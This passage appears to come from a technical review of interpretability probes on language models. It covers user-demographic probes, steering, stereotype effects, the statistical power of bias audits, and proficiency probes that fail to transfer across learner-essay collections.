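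Garg also trained the baseline on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those generated by Llama-2-Chat. Accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for status (the released data had no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education). Garg concludes that the baseline relies partly on the writing style of the model that produced the conversations. That seems right for age and status, since baselines trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations reached 93% and 97%. But the equivalent baseline for gender reached only 77%, so almost none of the drop comes from changing the source. The men and women in Llama-2-Chat's conversations are harder to tell apart by their words. This makes the probe's 85% on Reddit a little more impressive, although nobody has reported how a word counter would do on the same comments.

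Some probes do outperform a text-only baseline. Garg applied the same method to probes that predict the coordinates of places around the world from the activations of two Llama 2 models. The spelling of the names explained 61% of the variation in the coordinates, while the probes explained 88% and 91%, giving headroom scores of 0.70 and 0.77. For places within New York City, spelling explained 33% and the probes explained 22% and 36%, so those results don't show that the probes read anything beyond the names.

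Garg concludes that the dashboard's published accuracies cannot establish that the chatbot has a model of the user. This does not show that it has none. If the words already give the answer 98% of the time, a probe that reads a real inference about the user will score nearly the same as one that reads traces of the wording.

The probes did find something, despite the tie. The baseline uses the whole conversation, whereas a probe uses the activations at one token, so the activations at that token contain enough information to identify the user's group. Accuracy doesn't show whether that information is "this user is elderly" or "this conversation is about grandchildren and medication".

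### What steering says about a direction and its name

The steering experiments show that the probe directions affect the model's output. Steering made the model stop offering direct flights to Hawaii, which word counts cannot explain. If the directions held only a trace of the user's wording that later layers ignored, steering along them would not change the answers in such recognisable ways. Steering is therefore the best reply to Garg, who does not claim that the method tests whether a model uses what a probe finds.

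But steering along a direction changes everything the direction encodes. In the worked example of the previous section, the maximum-margin gender probe gave equal weight to gender and occupation. Steering along its weights would change both, and a judge looking for signs of gender would find them. Successful steering therefore shows that the model responds to the direction, but not that "gender" is the right label for it.

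The education experiments give a good reason to worry that a direction may not represent the attribute it is named after. When steered towards "some schooling", the model explained the central dogma of molecular biology as a game of telephone, with a delivery boy carrying messages from a big kid to a little kid. It explained supply and demand with toys, and used emoji in both answers. Both answers were suited to a child, and many of the role-played users in the "some schooling" group were presumably children, since the group covered elementary and middle school. A direction for childhood would have produced the same answers, and GPT-4 would have counted them as successes for education. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the model represents the attributes independently.

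The evidence for gender is stronger, because the model's answer changes in content as well as tone, for example from a French twist to a fade. But a direction that represents text about men could make the model suggest fades just as one that represents a male user could.

Garg's analysis of a model trained on the board game Othello shows that a probe's labels can be close to what the model represents without matching it. In Othello, discs change colour when the opponent captures them. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was right 74% of the time, less than the 80% of a baseline that knew who had placed each disc but ignored captures. When the labels were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, a linear probe on the same model reached 99%, against a baseline of 81%. Only the second set of labels matched what the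 model represents linearly.

Two useful checks are whether a random direction would have the same effect and whether steering one attribute also changes others. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran both in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They defined a model's belief about a user as its answers to multiple-choice questions about that user, and covered 13 attributes. They then learned to compress the activations from a conversation into 128 numbers. When they transformed these numbers and added them to the activations of a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation, the copy gave similar answers about the user.

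On Llama 3.1 8B, steering with directions from the compressed representation changed the model's answer about the target attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for directions of the same length from the ordinary activations and 13% for random directions. The ordinary directions, which are closer to what a standard probe provides, did only slightly better than random ones. Chen and colleagues steered more layers of a different model and judged whole replies, so their success rates may well hold up in a comparison with random directions. But the 13% result shows that disturbing the model in any direction will change some answers.

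Steering with the compressed representation changed the target attribute 78% of the time, but it also changed the answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time on average. Some of that is reasonable, since a belief that someone is a child should affect beliefs about their education. Still, the name of one attribute only loosely describes a direction that changes so many other answers.

### Stated identity against stereotyped topics

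The dashboard conversations mix what users say about themselves with topics stereotypically associated with a group, though a user model should treat these differently. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) criticised the data for this in *Reading Between the Prompts* and built conversations that separate the two.

Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on introductions. Some stated a group, as in "Hello, I'm a woman". Others did not, as in "Hello, how are you?", and these formed an extra class, "no information". All the probes reached 100% accuracy on introductions before the later half of the layers, which is unsurprising because the introductions contain the answer. The researchers then applied the probes again after a simulated user had talked to the model for six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The topics were either neutral, such as bread, or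 stereotypical, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men.

When users did not state their group, the probes often classified them according to stereotypes. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, the probe classified users as Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian topics. On Llama 3.1 8B the share rose from zero to 24.6%, and on OLMo 2 7B it stayed at zero.

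When the topics clashed with a stated identity, the outcome depended on the model and the group. The table gives the probe's readings after six rounds.

| Stated identity | Stereotyped topics | Gemma: read as stated group | Gemma: read as stereotyped group | Llama: read as stated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | 34.1% | 65.9% | 99.0% |
| White | Asian | 32.0% | 68.0% | 43.1% |
| Asian | White | 98.6% | 1.4% | 81.5% |
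| Female | Male | 69.0% | 29.4% | 55.0% |
| Male | Female | 55.8% | 41.4% | 60.6% |
| Non-binary | Female | 37.1% | 59.8% | 89.3% |
| Older adult | Teenager | 89.5% | 6.5% | 100.0% |

On Gemma, a few questions about miso soup and the like were usually enough to override a user's statement that they were Black or white. Stated age held up much better. On Llama the statement usually won, with gender the main weak spot: with stereotypically male topics, the probe read 38.6% of self-declared women as men. (Llama's low figure for white users is partly a problem of memory, since the probe recovered the stated race in only 64.7% of their neutral conversations.)

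These results are partial evidence for a user model. The introductions contain nothing about soup, so a word counter trained on them would have little basis for linking it to a group, unless the model's own replies happened to mention Asian food. The model itself must have connected the topics to the group. Neplenbroek and colleagues also found this connection in Gemma's output. As a completion of "I think the race of this user is", "Asian" was the most likely of the four groups in 98.4% of the conversations with Asian topics, compared with 0.8% of the neutral ones.

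The probes became unreliable once the conversation moved away from introductions. In neutral conversations where the user states no identity, the correct output is "no information", but Gemma's age probe classified every such user as a child, and its gender probe assigned a gender in 96% of cases. If a probe on the same model outputs "Asian", the model may represent the user as Asian, or the conversation may just have touched on Asian topics.

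The probes also predicted the models' answers poorly. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked the models for things like a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture. After stereotypically Asian topics came up, only 0.2% of Gemma's answers named an Asian group, although the probe had classified nearly all of these users as Asian. For Llama the share was 25.8%, although the probe reading was much weaker. Gemma's figure is too low because the keyword count missed answers that mentioned Lunar New Year without naming a group, but only a very large error would remove the mismatch.

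Steering the activations towards the stated group with these probes countered the stereotypes, and that group became the most likely completion in at least 77% of conversations for every group. Steering towards "no information" mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. A direction that represented not knowing who the user is should have made those mentions less frequent. At high strengths, the answers also broke down into just the group's name. This suggests that the successful directions worked at least partly by making that name more likely, as one would expect from probes trained on introductions containing it.

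### Data that would settle the question

Probes trained on artificially added cues transfer badly to ordinary chats. Holmov and colleagues placed cues for each attribute in front of everyday requests and trained probes on these prompts. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on such cues, using macro-F1, a measure that weights all groups equally and penalises both missed members and false alarms. The same probes scored 0.39 to 0.43 at predicting the model's own beliefs about users in natural conversations, as measured by its answers to questions. Probes trained on natural conversations reached 0.70 to 0.72. The activations therefore contained much of what the models believed about their users, but the first set of probes had learned to detect something else. The users' real attributes were unknown, so the study could not check whether the models' beliefs were correct.

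*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest data so far on users' real attributes. It used two collections with about 34,500 conversations from some 2,700 participants who had reported their own age, gender, education and other attributes. No participant appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a person's style. The probes usually beat guessing in some of the later layers, but not by much. The best macro-F1 scores were around 0.40 with all groups included, and around 0.70 for two groups of equal size.

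Neplenbroek and colleagues also found that a conversation's topic affects the model's advice. They ended each conversation with a question about what salary to ask for. With Gemma 3 12B, the recommendations for two users from the same group differed by $1,494 on average if they had discussed the same topic, and by $1,678 if they had not. Belonging to different groups added only $14 to the first difference and $3 to the second. Topics also vary between groups. Younger users, for instance, talk more about job hunting, which goes with lower recommended salaries. A model can therefore treat two groups differently without inferring anything about who the users are.

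These collections are nearly adequate, but the only baselines for the probes were random guessing and always guessing the most common group. A text-only baseline on the same split would show whether the activations provide any information beyond the words. Balancing topics across groups would also help.

Garg asks for data in which the wording does not cue the attribute. A chat model has only the text to go on, so some cues must remain, but they should be ones that a word counter cannot learn from the training examples and a model with some knowledge of the world can interpret. For example, one user might remember watching the moon landing at school, while another has homework about it. Their words overlap, but the first user is over sixty and the second probably isn't. If a probe trained on stated ages could tell such users apart while a text-only baseline stayed at chance, the wording could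 not explain the probe's success.

The data should also distinguish the user from other people mentioned in the conversation. Someone buying a present for their grandmother will use many of the words that a grandmother would use, but a probe for the user's age should give different readings for these two users. No published experiment has tested this, which matters for whether "user model" is the right name. Steering could be tested the same way. Changing the activations along the direction for the user's age should change advice about the user's own retirement but not the choice of present for the grandmother.

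## Probes for demographic content in text, and why a weak result can mislead

The probes in the previous section estimated who was writing. Many bias audits instead probe whether a text is about a man or a woman, or a Christian or a Muslim, which is a simpler question. Such probes are nearly perfect when every test sentence contains a word like "man" or "Muslim", but the same kind of probe can look mediocre or even useless when most sentences contain no such word. Hai and Li argue that auditors can't interpret either result without knowing how many of the sentences mention a group.

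### Perfect on one test set, mediocre on another

Hai and Li built their sentences from 340 contexts, each placing a profession, trait or activity in a fixed frame, such as "The … works as a carpenter". For each attribute, they filled the gap with matched words, such as "man" and "woman" or "young employee" and "elderly employee", which gave 680 marked sentences. Filling the gap with "person" or "individual" gave 680 neutral sentences in the same contexts. A neutral sentence has no correct gender label, so they assigned its label at random.

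They trained linear probes on the middle layer of each of six language models, averaging the activations over all the tokens in a sentence. They scored the probes by cross-validation, splitting the sentences into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part had been the test set. They kept both members of each matched pair in the same part.

On marked sentences, the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. Hai and Li then made mixed sets of 90 marked and 210 neutral sentences. The table gives the AUC on these mixed sets and the class separation s, which they measured on marked sentences only.

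| Model | Gender | Race | Religion | Age | Range of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.699 | 0.708 | 0.713 | 0.711 | 10.4–18.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.702 | 0.728 | 0.722 | 0.726 | 14.2–27.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.691 | 0.715 | 0.716 | 0.708 | 16.4–33.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.715 | 0.729 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 18.7–39.8 |
| BERT-base | 0.671 | 0.698 | 0.720 | 0.706 | 13.3–25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.686 | 0.722 | 0.718 | 0.721 | 8.3–18.5 |

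Class separation (s) is the distance between the two groups' average activations, relative to how much activations vary within each group. If s is 1, the best probe's average scores for the two groups differ by one standard deviation. A separation of 8 is already large enough to give an AUC of 1.000, so AUC can't show that GPT-2 XL separates young from elderly people far more widely (s = 39.8) than Qwen separates men from women (s = 8.3).

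### Where 0.755 comes from

The AUC rests on random pairs of sentences, one from each group. If a share a of the sentences is marked, there are three cases to consider:

- Both sentences are marked, with probability a². Their scores differ by s on average. Each varies with a standard deviation of 1, so the difference varies with a standard deviation of √2, and the probe ranks the pair correctly with probability Φ(s/√2). Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.
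- Only one is marked, with probability 2a(1 − a). If neutral sentences lie halfway between the two groups, the average difference is s/2 and the probability of a correct ranking is Φ(s/(2√2)).
- Neither is marked, with probability (1 − a)². The labels are random, so the probability is one half.

Adding these up gives the highest AUC that a probe can reach:

best AUC = a²Φ(s/√2) + 2a(1 − a)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − a)²/2

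When s is large, both values of Φ are practically 1. For a = 0.3, the terms are then 0.09, 0.42 and 0.245, which add up to 0.755. The next table shows the results for smaller separations.

| Separation s | All sentences marked | 30% marked | 10% marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.581 | 0.527 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.647 | 0.551 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.722 | 0.581 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.754 | 0.595 |
| Very large | 1.000 | 0.755 | 0.595 |

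Even a person who sorted the sentences perfectly would get an AUC of only 0.755, because nobody can predict random labels. The measured AUCs of 0.67 to 0.73 fall only 0.03 to 0.08 short of that maximum. Hai and Li attribute the shortfall to the small training sets, which is plausible given that 70% of the labels in those sets were noise. So the drop from 1.000 does not mean that the models represent gender weakly, or that the probes are bad at finding it.

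A more complicated classifier doesn't help. Under the formula's assumptions, the maximum applies to nonlinear probes too, and in practice they did worse than linear ones. Over 72 combinations of model, attribute and marked share, the median AUC was 0.015 below the linear probe's for a small neural network and 0.068 below for a nonlinear support vector machine.

Hai and Li also used the formula to predict the AUC at nine different marked shares. The typical error was 0.015 and the largest was 0.048. This is a weaker test of the theory than it sounds, because once s exceeds about 6, as it did for every model, the formula is almost exactly 1/2 + a(2 − a)/2, which depends only on the share of sentences with random labels and not on the model.

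The formula also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in each group, and that neutral sentences lie near the midpoint. The midpoint assumption held reasonably well in 22 of the 24 combinations. It failed for religion in GPT-2 Medium and Large, but this did not make the predictions noticeably worse.

Template sentences exaggerate the separation s. When another language model paraphrased them, the AUC on marked sentences stayed between 0.984 and 1.000, but s fell by roughly half in the two GPT-2 models tested. In Qwen, the only recent model of the six, s fell further, from 8.3 to 2.8 for gender and from 18.5 to 4.5 for age. With s = 2.8 and 30% of sentences marked, the formula gives a best AUC of about 0.69 instead of 0.755. At such values, the model's properties start to matter again, so natural text would test the theory better than the templates. Researchers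 would also need to test larger models, since Qwen has only 7 billion parameters and the other five have at most 1.5 billion.

### How large an audit has to be

An AUC slightly above 0.5 may be due to chance. If the probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, the AUC on n held-out sentences, half from each group, varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). For 300 sentences this is 0.033. A test with a 5% false positive rate therefore requires an AUC of at least 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.033, or about 0.555.

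When s is large, the formula for the best AUC gives 0.555 at a marked share of 5.7%, or 17 of the 300 sentences. This share is the detection threshold, which Hai and Li put at 5% to 6%. At the threshold, even the best possible probe passes only half the time, and an auditor would probably want better odds. The values below come from the same calculation.

| Sentences tested | Marked share for a 50% chance of detection | Marked share for an 80% chance |
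|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| 300 | 5.7% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 4.7% |

If s is small, the threshold depends on it as well. For a 50% chance of detection it is then approximately

a\* = 2.05 × 1.645 / (s√n)

With s = 1 and 300 sentences, an ideal probe would need about 19% of them to be marked. Real probes need a larger share. In simulations where Hai and Li knew the true separation, trained probes needed a marked share 2 to 2.5 times the threshold.

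Suppose an auditor tests 100 sentences and gets an AUC of 0.55. This is not significant, because the cut-off for 100 sentences is about 0.595. But if only 5% of the sentences are marked, meaning that they mention a man or a woman, the best possible AUC is also about 0.55. The audit was then too small to find anything, and its result doesn't show that the model has no gender bias. Hai and Li propose counting the marked sentences first, working out how many sentences the test needs, and reporting an audit that has fewer as underpowered.

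Auditing with more demographically marked sentences makes the statistics sounder, but a probe's success or failure still doesn't show whether the model is biased. With enough of these sentences, a probe will nearly always succeed, because any competent language model distinguishes "man" from "woman" and would struggle to use pronouns correctly if it didn't.

### False positives

The simple test above is exact for a single held-out set scored by a fixed probe. Cross-validation violates this condition because the probe that scores one sentence was trained on the labels of the others. To measure the effect, Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on random numbers in place of activations, usually 1,000 times per setting. The random numbers contained no signal, so a correct test should have reported a detection at most 5% of the time.

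They repeated each cross-validation with five random splits of the data. An early version of their analysis treated the five results as independent, although they came from the same sentences, and gave false positives in 22% to 37% of runs. Averaging the five results and using the ordinary standard deviation reduced this rate to between 7% and 11%. Multiplying the standard deviation by 1.4 reduced it further, to between 1.7% and 4.1%. For 300 sentences, this multiplication raises the cut-off from 0.555 to about 0.577 and the threshold for the marked share to about 8%.

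Even the corrected test gave 12% false positives when the researchers drew 1,000 sentences from a pool of 680, so some were repeated. Running many tests also raises the risk of a false positive. With the ordinary standard deviation, a set of 24 tests on pure noise produced at least one false detection in 83% to 95% of cases. The 24 detections on the mixed sets were weak, with scores far from 1.0, but they were not due to chance, since all of them passed the corrected test, even at a stricter cut-off that allows for the number of tests.

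A small audit can also exaggerate the separation. In a simulation with 768 activations, 300 sentences and no real difference between the groups, the obvious estimate of s was 3.24. Hai and Li instead estimated this difference separately on each half of the data and combined the two estimates, which gave 0.50.

### When gender goes with the context

In the main experiment, every context appeared equally often with each group, so context could not help the probe predict the group. For gender, Hai and Li then selected training sentences so that the label correlated with whether the sentence described a profession or a trait. They tested these probes on balanced data, again with 30% of sentences marked.

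The AUC fell from 0.699 without the correlation to 0.615 at a correlation of 0.8. We would expect a drop if the probe had started to rely on context, as in the margin argument. However, each value came from a single random selection of sentences, and the AUC was higher at a correlation of 0.2 than at zero. The experiment therefore suggests that correlated training data do some harm, but it doesn't establish how much harm a given correlation does. When every sentence was marked, the effect disappeared because all the AUCs were near 1.0, so an auditor who tests only on sentences about "the man" and "the woman" would miss the problem.

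### Neutral sentences and stereotypes

A probe could produce all the results so far without relying on stereotypes, simply by recognising words such as "man", "father" and "uncle". The results by layer are consistent with this. Hai and Li compared all the layers of GPT-2 Small and BERT on mixed sets. In five of the eight combinations of model and attribute, the best layer was the first or second, where activations still closely reflect the individual words.

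Another experiment comes closer to measuring bias. Hai and Li applied the gender probe trained on marked sentences to 160 neutral sentences about 16 professions dominated by men or by women, such as mechanic and nurse. They checked whether the probe scored the two kinds of profession differently. The AUC was between 0.688 and 0.873, highest for Qwen. The probe was not trained on any neutral sentences, and the contexts were balanced, so it could not have learned in training which professions go with which gender, and the association must come from the models' activations.

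Probes trained directly on the neutral sentences separated the two kinds of profession with an AUC of 1.000. This result is less informative because each profession appeared in five sentence frames, so a probe could learn the word "nurse" from one frame during training and identify it in another during the test.

This association matters for any audit that uses prompts without a stated gender. If the gender probe on Qwen scores "the person works as a nurse" as female, the score may reflect a stereotype in the model rather than information about the person in the text. The association also limits the formula, which assumes that neutral sentences carry no information about their labels. When Hai and Li gave three quarters of the neutral profession sentences the stereotypical label, the AUC at small marked shares levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 instead of approaching 0.5. In natural text, where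 nurses are more often women, counting words like "man" and "woman" would therefore underestimate how much a probe can find.

### Does the information affect what the model does?

Hai and Li acknowledge that detecting demographic words is evidence about a model's representations, not about harm. *It's How You Ask* provides some direct evidence of this difference. It probed for the gender of the name signed under a prompt and also tested whether the name changed the replies. Probes could recover the name's gender better than chance, but the name did not significantly affect the length, complexity or style of the emails, job applications and resignation letters that the model wrote. Prompts with more hedges and tag questions, which women use more often on average, did get plainer and less formal replies.

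This comparison is indirect, because the probes were trained on the small open model Llama 3.2 3B and the replies came from GPT-4. A name might also affect things the study did not measure, such as a recommended salary. Still, the probe result alone is not enough to predict biased replies.

Even within one model, a probe may work best at a different layer from the one where the information most affects the model's output. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, studied questions whose context contradicts a stereotype. For example, a grandson struggles with a phone app while his grandfather gives advice, and the question is who was uncomfortable with the phone. They added either the correct or the stereotypical answer to the text and trained probes to tell which it was. They then estimated how strongly each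 layer influenced the model's choice, using attribution patching, which approximates the effect of replacing a layer's activations with those from another input.

The probes did best in the middle layers, with macro-F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, but the estimated influence was greatest at the last layer in all three models. The two peaks were 36% to 53% of the model's depth apart. Some of this gap may come from the method, since the approximation extrapolates through more of the network when it starts from an earlier layer. Even so, the gap is a reason not to choose a layer for an intervention just because a probe works well there.

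In other cases, demographic directions do affect decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) studied language models that screen job applicants. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between racial or gender groups. The researchers used a simple artificial dataset to find directions correlated with race and gender, then neutralised them while the model was running. This reduced the differences to below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. The directions may also have contained correlated features, but they affected who got an interview, which the researchers could establish only by testing the decisions themselves.

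### Measuring bias from concept directions alone

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, propose to skip the test of behaviour. Their method, BiasLens, measures whether a concept such as "doctor" lies closer to "male" or to "female" inside the model. It works as follows:

1. For each concept, GPT-4o writes 150 short sentences about it, and another 150 come from a large collection of web text.
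2. At every layer, a linear classifier learns to separate the two sets from the activations at the last token. Its weights give a direction for the concept.
3. The model processes a short prompt, such as "Identified as", while the method steers each layer along the concept's direction until the classifier is 99.9% sure that the concept is present.
4. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large number of more interpretable features, processes the final activations with and without steering. The difference is the concept's vector, C.

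The bias score compares the angles between these vectors:

bias = |cos(C_doctor, C_male) − cos(C_doctor, C_female)|

The classifiers' mean accuracy across 50 concepts per model was between 99.5% and 99.9% for the three models tested, and the lowest single accuracy was 81.7%. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust to the choice of training sentences, but they did not test this by training on different sentences and comparing the bias scores. GPT-4o wrote all the positive examples, following instructions to describe a concept in at most ten words, while the negative examples were snippets from the web. A classifier could therefore reach high accuracy by detecting the difference in style rather than the concept.

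This problem may be partly cancelled out in the bias score. If the directions for "doctor", "male" and "female" all contain the same element of GPT-4o's style, that element raises both cosines by a similar amount, and subtracting one cosine from the other removes much of its effect. Stylistic differences between the sentences about men and those about women would remain. GPT-4o's sentences about other concepts would be better negative examples.

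Gao and colleagues checked the score by comparing it with existing measures of bias. Four of these measured whether a model classified a review's sentiment differently depending on what it mentioned, such as food or acting. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two measures rank the concepts in the same order and −1 means they rank them in reverse order.

| Measure of behaviour | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
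|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in F1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Individual fairness | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Group fairness | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Each correlation rests on only six concepts, so reordering two or three of them can change it greatly. On Llama, BiasLens has a perfect positive correlation with one measure and an almost perfect negative correlation with another. The measures also conflict with each other there, so it's hard to tell which one is wrong. For gender and occupation, the correlation with a test based on sentence similarity was 0.79, 0.73 and 0.42 for the three models. With a test of how well the model predicts sentences pairing an occupation with "he" or "she", it was 0.49, 0.31 and 0.15. The steering prompt also differed between models, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prompt could affect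 the results.

BiasLens seems most useful for suggesting which biases to test for. It needs no labelled test set, so researchers can quickly score many combinations of concepts. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, the scores for "surgery" were 0.11 for public against private insurance and 0.03 for white against black. But the score is an absolute difference, so it doesn't show which kind of insurance is closer to "surgery", or whether the model would recommend surgery more often to patients with that insurance. To find out what the model would recommend, researchers would have to give it descriptions of patients who differ only in their insurance and compare its advice.

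### Scoring a probe against the model's own answers

Another way to connect probes with behaviour is to train them to predict it. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, using multiple-choice questions about gender. Each question had a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical one, and one meaning "unknown", which was always correct because the question did not contain enough information. The researchers trained small nonlinear probes to predict which kind of answer the model had chosen. They call the share of predictions that matched the model's choice probe fidelity, whether or not that choice was right.

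Fidelity was often above 90%, and Pearman and colleagues conclude from this that gender bias is encoded in the activations. They also found that the bias was still encoded there when the model reasoned step by step before answering. However, a model that nearly always answers "unknown" is easy to predict. For Qwen2.5-7B answering without step-by-step reasoning, the table compares two layers with a rule that always predicts "unknown".

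| Benchmark | Always predicting "unknown" | Fidelity, layer 8 | Macro-F1, layer 8 | Fidelity, layer 20 | Macro-F1, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 98.4% | 91.8% | 0.46 | 99.3% | 0.77 |
| SocioEconomicQA | 95.1% | 73.5% | 0.45 | 99.0% | 0.82 |
| StereoSet | 80.0% | 92.5% | 0.62 | 100.0% | 1.00 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 70.0% | 77.5% | 0.46 | 95.0% | 0.89 |

At layer 8, the probe's fidelity of 91.8% on BBQ is lower than it would get by ignoring the activations. Macro-F1 reveals the problem because it weights all kinds of answer equally. For the larger Qwen2.5-32B, several BBQ probes had a fidelity of 99.8% but a macro-F1 of about 0.50, which is what a probe gets if it never identifies a biased answer. Pearman and colleagues excluded that model's results on BBQ and SocioEconomicQA for this reason.

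The layer 20 probes do much better than the simple rule, so they detect some signal. But the perfect score on StereoSet comes from a test set of about 40 questions, and the model gave a biased answer to only about eight of them. Pearman and colleagues also warn that leakage between the training and test data may have inflated the results.

A more basic problem is that the probe read activations from after the model had answered. The researchers added the model's answer to the end of the prompt and took the activations at that last token, so the input already included the number of the chosen option. Because the order of the options varied, the probe couldn't classify the answer from the number alone, but the model can match the number to its option in the question. A probe that separates stereotypical from anti-stereotypical answers at this point shows that the activations distinguish the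 two, but not that this distinction led the model to choose one of them.

Fidelity would be much more informative if researchers took the activations just before the answer. If a probe could then predict which questions would get a stereotypical answer better than the simple rule does, it would at least give a warning of biased behaviour. To test whether the probe's direction causes that behaviour, researchers could change the activations along that direction and see whether the model chose differently.

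## Probes for writing proficiency and for a tendency to answer yes

Testing a probe on held-out examples from its own data set usually doesn't reveal that the probe relies on a feature correlated with the attribute, so a stricter test holds out a whole data set. With nine data sets, researchers train a probe on eight, test it on the ninth, and repeat until each has been the test set once. A feature that correlates with the attribute only in the training sets then stops helping, even if nobody has thought of or labelled it. But the test can't detect reliance on a feature that correlates with the attribute in every data set, and a failure doesn't show which of the many differences between the data sets caused it.

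In this test, probes for how well someone writes a foreign language did badly, while probes for how often a model answers yes did fairly well.

### Nine collections of learners' essays

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, asked whether language models represent proficiency in the same way for every language. They used 6,049 essays labeled with levels from the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. Few essays were at C2, so they merged C1 and C2 into C+. The average levels in the table are on a scale from 1 (A1) to 5 (C+).

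| Collection | Language | Essays | Average level | Where the levels come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZAEBUC | Arabic | 209 | 3.5 | Average of three raters |
| CEFR-ASAG | English | 299 | 3.2 | Average of three raters |
| ICLE500 | English | 488 | 4.1 | 37 judges compared essays in pairs |
| ELLE | Estonian | 1,352 | 3.4 | Not stated |
| MERLIN | Czech | 439 | 2.8 | Standardised exams |
| MERLIN | German | 1,033 | 3.0 | Standardised exams |
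| MERLIN | Italian | 806 | 2.5 | Standardised exams |
| COPLE2 | Portuguese | 942 | 2.7 | School tests and official exams |
| PEAPL2 | Portuguese | 481 | 2.8 | Level of the writer's course |

The probes used activations from every fifth layer of seven embedding models, which are language models that turn a text into a list of numbers for search and comparison. The models had between 0.3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Three of the five types of probe were linear. Linear regression predicts the proficiency level as a number, ordinal regression also allows the steps between levels to differ in size, and logistic regression gives each level its own score. The other two were small neural networks, one predicting a number and one choosing a level. The baseline used only the essay's length and its average sentence and word lengths, without any activations.

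The score was quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a standard measure of agreement between two sets of grades:

QWK = 1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared error if the predictions were shuffled)

Suppose four essays have levels 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a probe predicts 2, 3, 4 and 4. Its mean squared error is 0.25. Pairing every prediction with every essay gives a mean squared error of 1.25, so the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.8. Perfect agreement scores 1, and a probe that predicts the same level for every essay scores 0.

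Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan held out 20% of the essays for the ordinary test and one collection at a time for the stricter one. The table shows averages over all probe types and layers.

| Model | Ordinary test | Unseen collection |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (lengths only) | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Gemma, 0.3 billion parameters | 0.475 | 0.311 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.626 | 0.384 |
| E5-Large, 0.6 billion | 0.601 | 0.420 |
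| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.661 | 0.372 |
| E5-Mistral, 7 billion | 0.533 | 0.317 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.643 | 0.352 |
| Llama-Nemotron, 8 billion | 0.572 | 0.360 |

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan report that average agreement fell from 0.587 on the ordinary test to 0.379 on unseen collections, and the probes' lead over the baseline fell from 0.141 to 0.043. The lead on unseen collections may be even smaller. Averaging the seven models' scores gives 0.587 for the ordinary test, as reported, but 0.359 for unseen collections, which would leave a lead of only 0.023. The probes on two of the models did worse than the baseline on unseen collections.

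Picking the best layer for each probe gives higher scores, but choosing a layer by its test result overstates how well the probe works. The best combination on the ordinary test was a neural network on the largest Qwen3 model, which scored 0.740 on that test and 0.473 on unseen collections. Linear regression on E5-Large did best on unseen collections, with 0.520, but scored only 0.640 on the ordinary test, so someone choosing a probe by its ordinary test score would not have picked it.

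### Are the probes reading language and topic?

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan think the probes learned features of the collections, such as language, topic and type of task. Exam boards set different tasks for different levels, so a probe could learn to associate letters to a friend with A2. The average level in these data also differs between languages.

The published counts show how much this could help. A probe that only recognised which collection an essay came from, and gave it that collection's average level rounded to a whole number, would label the Italian essays 2, the ICLE500 essays 4 and all the others 3. It would have a QWK of 0.23 on all the essays together without measuring how well any of them was written. Its QWK within any one collection would be 0. Recognising the collection should be easy, since five of the seven languages occur in only one collection.

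On unseen collections, the linear regression probe for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model often predicted levels below A1 or above C+. From about layer 27, its rescaled predictions spread almost evenly over the range, while the real levels cluster around the middle. Such a probe is clearly no longer tracking proficiency, but these errors don't show what it tracks instead. In the same model's last layer, a neural-network probe did worst on Estonian and Arabic, the only non-Indo-European languages in the set. That fits the idea that language matters. However, the Arabic collection is also the smallest, with more than half its essays at one level, and the Estonian collection comes with no explanation of how it was graded.

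Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan could have tested the cause of the drop more directly by holding out topics within a single collection, or by checking whether a probe's errors vary with topic when proficiency stays the same. Without such tests, language and topic remain plausible explanations, but so do others.

### Grading scales and other explanations

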